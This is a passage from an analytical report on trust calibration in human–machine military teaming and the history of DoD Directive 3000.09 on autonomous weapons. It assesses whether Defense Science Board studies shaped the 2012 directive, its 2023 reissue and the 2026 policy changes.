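*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), the final report on a series of Air Force-funded studies, describes an experiment in which sixty people defended simulated ships from missiles with a partner, either a human or an autonomous agent. Those told that the partner was a teammate reported more trust than those told it was a tool, but they performed no better. In a follow-up with another sixty people, pairs who first set goals and agreed on roles trusted more and scored higher than pairs who had only played a cooperative version of Tetris. Joint preparation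 may therefore be worth the time, while calling a machine a teammate may raise trust without improving performance.

### Experiments on reliance

Shaw's team also studied calibration directly by having 161 students supervise four simulated drones that labeled vehicles as friendly or enemy. For some students, one of the four was right only 70% of the time. Students who knew nothing about the drones' accuracy rated all four about equally, so one bad drone lowered their trust in three perfect ones. When the researchers disclosed each drone's accuracy and gave feedback after every answer, the students' trust ratings followed the real differences much more closely, but their performance hardly improved. The board wanted this kind of disclosure, but the result suggests that better-calibrated opinions may not be enough to change what people do.

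In another experiment, Shaw gave thirty people $50 each and told them they would lose either $10 or $40 if they performed badly at air defense. Those who stood to lose $40 intervened more often in the area assigned to an autonomous partner but did not score significantly higher. Shaw concluded that people may rely too little on automation when the stakes are high.

The evidence for that is weak. More enemies got through in the partner's area than in the participant's own, so intervening may have been reasonable. Participants also earned fewer points for destroying an enemy in the partner's area than for letting the partner do it, which would have lowered the scores of those who intervened.

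Evidence from people in military training is rarer. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the results with those of 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, taken from the survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer.

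In the easier rounds, where participants could check the features against a guide, the cadets over-relied on the algorithm less often than the civilians did. They switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. But they rejected correct advice about as often, in 44.4% of trials compared with 45.1%.

It is unclear how much of this is due to military training. The cadets were better at the task, averaging 77% in practice against the civilians' 52%, and they took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. The cadets still had a lower rate of over-reliance after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and AI background. Other differences between the groups could explain the gap, and cadets are not yet officers with combat experience.

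The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The description made little difference to the civilians. The cadets' response is encouraging for the board's view that testing can guide trust. But the researchers had randomized whether the advice was right, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, and the cadets were responding only to the description. In the field, such a description would justify trust only if the testing behind it was sound.

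Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* identifies over-reliance as the chief danger when people and machines work together. Among the cadets, rejecting good advice was more than eleven times as common as accepting bad advice. But one wrongly accepted target may do more harm than many missed ones, so the more common error is not necessarily the more dangerous. Some of the rejections also came from people who were simply confident in their first answer.

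Operators' confidence in their own judgment may explain much of their reluctance to rely on machines. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people made too little use of AI predictions, more because they overrated their own judgment than because they underrated the AI. Fact-checking differs greatly from combat, but if soldiers behave similarly, better evidence about the machine would solve only part of the problem. Operators would also need to see how often they themselves are wrong.

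## Directive 3000.09 and later policy: what influence can be shown

On 21 November 2012, Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed Directive 3000.09, DoD's policy on autonomy in weapons. There is little evidence that the board's first autonomy report, which its chairman had forwarded four months earlier, led to the directive. The best proof of influence would be a policy document that credits the board. Similar wording is weaker evidence, because the report and the policy may both draw on the same research or accidents.

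### What the directive requires

Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), designers must build these weapons so that the people commanding and operating them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive contains no definition of "appropriate". It divides weapons into three classes according to what the operator does:

| Class | The operator's part | Senior review under the 2012 text |
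|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the target or a specific group of targets | Normally no |
| Human-supervised autonomous | Can step in and stop the weapon, which selects and engages targets itself | Not for defending crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or mass attacks, if the weapon does not select people as targets |
| Autonomous without such supervision | Activates the weapon and need do nothing more | Yes, except for non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some jamming |

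The directive allows DoD to develop and field a weapon that chooses its own human targets if three senior officials approve it before formal development and again before fielding. In 2012 these officials were the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

Even military leaders have misunderstood the policy. In *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, the Washington think tank CSIS quotes a colonel in DoD's counter-drone office who said in 2021 that existing policy required a human "within the decision cycle" to authorize an attack. CSIS says he was wrong.

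A stricter rule applies to lost communications. An armed, semi-autonomous drone that loses its radio link may still attack a target that an operator has already selected, but it must not choose a new one.

The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles, cyber systems or mines, so most of what the board wrote about, including logistics, intelligence analysis and cyber defense, falls outside it. The lethal undersea vehicles that the board proposed for an experimental minefield in 2016 might also fall outside it, since the directive does not specify whether an armed vehicle that moves can count as a mine.

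### Who drafted it

Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the directive, according to the introduction to Scharre (2023), *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. The group worked for the Under Secretary for Policy, but the board had written its report for the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics. The acquisition office still had a stake in the directive, which gave it a vote in the senior review and responsibility for testing standards and research into new test methods, so someone there may well have shown the report to the drafters.

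The directive itself contains no sign of the report's influence. The board's report is not among its eight references, but these are all DoD's own rules and procedures, so a reader would not expect to find an advisory report there. The timing is a better reason to doubt that the report had influence. It became public less than three months before Carter signed the directive, and even if the drafters saw it in July, a policy involving so many offices was probably well advanced by then.

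In *A human touch*, Saxon (2016) examined the legal, policy and military background to the directive's drafting. The chapter's published summary does not mention the board. According to Saxon, the drafters defined autonomous weapons by their ability to select and engage targets because they wanted to focus on lethality, a much narrower concern than the board's.

### Testing, interfaces and training

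The 2012 task force and the directive's drafters both wanted realistic tests and worried about unplanned behavior. The directive requires testers to analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior", and the task force had complained that no tool could predict how a swarm would behave.

The directive and the task force differ on how to test, however. If engineers change a weapon's software after its first operational tests, the directive requires a regression test, which checks whether the change has broken something that worked before. Testers must also identify any new "operating states" and examine the weapon in each one. This works well when testers can list the states a system might be in. The task force thought hidden assumptions were more dangerous than anything on such a list, and preferred continuous testing in the real world.

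The directive requires interfaces to have controls that trained operators can readily understand, "traceable feedback on system status", and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The task force had asked for research on making a system's reasons clearer to its users, which is more ambitious because a drone can report that it is heading home without explaining why. Human-factors researchers had recommended clear feedback long before 2012, so this overlap is weak evidence that the task force influenced the directive.

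The 2012 directive requires the services to make sure that operators and commanders understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of a weapon's autonomy, but it does not use the word "trust." This requirement is arguably better than the task force's advice on training, which mentioned only building trust.

### Human control and levels of autonomy

The directive is more permissive than the 2012 report about human approval of attacks. The task force called a human in the loop essential for weapons release, but the directive allows a supervised weapon to fire with a person only on the loop, and it allows senior officials to approve a weapon with no supervision. The colonel's account of DoD policy was mistaken, but it fairly summarizes the task force's advice.

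The directive's three classes of weapon do not really conflict with the task force's advice that DoD abandon levels of autonomy. They may look like such levels, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the directive as defining "different levels of autonomy". The task force objected to planners who gave a whole vehicle one level and then treated each higher level as progress. The directive's classes concern a single function, selecting and engaging targets, and DoD uses them to decide which weapons need extra review. A drone may take off, navigate and land by itself and still be semi-autonomous, as long as a person chooses its targets.

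A weapon can belong to more than one class if crews can switch it between modes with different amounts of autonomy, as they can with Aegis and Patriot. The task force would have recognized this difficulty. In 2023 DoD clarified that a weapon with any autonomous mode needs senior review, unless an exemption applies.

### The 2015 research roadmap

The clearest acknowledged use of the 2012 report was in research planning. DoD's Autonomy Community of Interest coordinates autonomy research among scientists, engineers and buyers across the department. Its leader presented the group's plans at an industry conference in March 2015, with a slide on the 2012 report as background (Bornstein 2015, *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*). The slide gave the board's definition of autonomy, the three views in its reference framework, and its advice to buy software separately from vehicles and develop new test techniques.

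Bornstein summarized the board's advice on testing as a call for techniques "that focus on the unique challenges of autonomy". The group used the same phrase to describe testing, one of its four research areas. This is good evidence that, beyond being cited, the report at least affected how DoD's researchers described their work.

It is harder to show that the report changed what they did. The president's budget for fiscal year 2015 included $149 million for autonomy research, but Bornstein's slides do not link any of that money to the board's advice. The group also did not organize its research around the three views. Its other research areas were machine perception and reasoning, interaction between people and machines, and teams of machines.

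By then the group had made calibrated trust a research goal, more than a year before the board published its chapter on the subject. It also planned to study how to monitor systems while they are running and correct bad decisions. Bornstein became one of the 2016 study's two executive secretaries, and three other leaders of the group's research were among the study's government advisers. Any similarity between the 2016 study and DoD's later research could therefore reflect the board's influence on the researchers or theirs on the board.

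### How the 2016 study described the directive

The directive was already policy by the time of the second study. Its chief drafter, Scharre, who had moved to the think tank CNAS, gave a briefing at the study's first session in February 2015.

The study's summary of the directive nevertheless contains a serious error. The Defense Science Board wrote that human-supervised weapons allow a person to intervene and stop an engagement, "with the exception of time-critical attacks on platforms or installations". The directive actually allows these weapons to defend against such attacks without senior review. The exception in that passage of the directive bars them from selecting people as targets.

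According to the board's summary, the crew of a ship with a gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles might be unable to stop it during a missile attack. Under the directive, the gun counts as human-supervised only if its designers have given the crew a way to stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The board's mistake, which appears in a chapter about when people should trust machines, concerns the kind of situation in which supervision is most difficult.

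The board suggested that a person on the loop could let a system exceed its designed constraints. Commanders who applied this idea to weapons would also violate the directive, which requires them to use autonomous weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing and certification.

### Ethical principles and the 2023 reissue

In February 2020 the Secretary of Defense adopted five principles for AI: it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The principles were based on recommendations by the Defense Innovation Board, which later merged with the DSB.

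The principle that AI should be governable requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behavior. This resembles what the 2016 study called directability, but directability was broader because it also included correcting a system and letting it continue.

The 2016 study and the traceability principle both use the word "auditable," but for different things. The board wanted each machine to keep an unalterable record of the reasoning behind its actions. The principle calls for auditable methods, data sources and design documents, so that staff understand how DoD built the AI and how it works. Investigators with excellent design records might still not know why a drone turned off its route.

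DoD reissued the directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, on 25 January 2023. The new version incorporates the five ethical principles of 2020 and adds a requirement that a weapon's technology and data be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". In his commentary, Scharre links this wording to the principles and to the difficulty of explaining deep learning, a method that trains large neural networks on data. The directive therefore has a documented link to the 2020 principles, but only similar vocabulary connects it to the 2016 study.

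The closer match is in testing after fielding. The 2012 directive required new tests when engineers changed a weapon. The 2023 version also requires DoD to monitor for changes in the operating environment, the data a weapon receives and the way people use it, since any of these could cause failures. This closely resembles the board's argument that a system can pass its tests and later become untrustworthy because its surroundings have changed. The drafters may have taken the idea from the board, but they had other sources. The 2020 principles already called for testing across "entire life cycles", and Scharre explains the new monitoring as a response to the brittleness of AI.

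The 2016 study did not recommend who should decide how much evidence is enough. The 2023 directive also addresses this question: the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering now oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The directive itself sets no numerical thresholds, so its value depends on what that office produces.

Two other changes make the directive less absolute. Testing and training once had to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, and now they must provide "sufficient confidence", which Scharre considers a softer requirement. The new text also defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission. The new wording is more realistic about what testing can achieve, but it leaves DoD to decide what is acceptable.

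### The dispute over the 2023 text

Human Rights Watch (2023) credited DoD with adding some design constraints and review requirements. Its main complaint was that the updated directive kept "the basic structure and substance" of the old one, including waivers and ambiguous key terms. Michael Horowitz, the DoD official who led the update, did not really dispute that the basic policy was unchanged. Inside Defense quoted him as calling the update "not a major policy change" and describing the revisions as minor clarifications.

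The complaint about waivers deserves attention. In 2012 the Deputy Secretary could waive the senior review for an urgent military need, except for the legal part of that review. The 2023 waiver clause drops this exception. A separate passage still requires the services to carry out legal reviews, and the waiver clause doesn't cover the testing rules, so a waiver would remove the senior officials' check on legal reviews and testing but not the duty to do them. Even so, the prototypes that DoD rushed to Iraq and Afghanistan are a reason to worry about exceptions for urgent need.

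The new text also widened the exemptions. As Scharre points out, DoD can now put a supervised defensive weapon on an uncrewed ship without special approval.

A DoD spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the directive allows the department to develop autonomous weapons "safely, responsibly, and in accordance with the law", but would not discuss the review of any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Without knowing which weapons DoD has approved or rejected, outsiders cannot judge how demanding the review process is.

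The argument for the board's influence is stronger for the 2023 update. According to Lawfare, some DoD leaders had treated the 2012 directive's review as a "de-facto bureaucratic barricade" to autonomous systems. If so, the directive may have discouraged the wider use the board wanted, even though it banned nothing. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense thought the 2023 version, with its flowchart and a working group to advise weapons programs, turned a vague process into one officials could follow.

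### The 2026 review and the new command

The 2023 version of the directive was still the latest when the Congressional Research Service (2026) described US policy in March 2026. On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), or NSPM-11. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the memorandum ordered DoD to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether DoD met it.

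The revision could determine how binding the ethical principles are for weapons. Designers and commanders must follow them while the 2023 text is in effect. If a new version omitted them, the auditability requirement and the duty to monitor weapons after fielding could remain, because the directive states both separately from the principles.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. The board had also called for speed in 2016, but alongside new testing methods and red teams. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego questioned the "compressed" timetable for rewriting the directive and asked Secretary Hegseth how DoD would limit unintended harm to Americans and allies.

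DoD has also been changing who manages autonomous systems. In July, Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that Hegseth had ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together and improve military drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

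These changes fit the board's wish for senior attention to autonomy, but not its preference for a committee over a large new organization. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will set up its own component of the command, which may help DoD avoid some of the handover problems that worried the board. The heavy use of drones in Ukraine is probably a stronger reason for the new command than a recommendation from ten years earlier.
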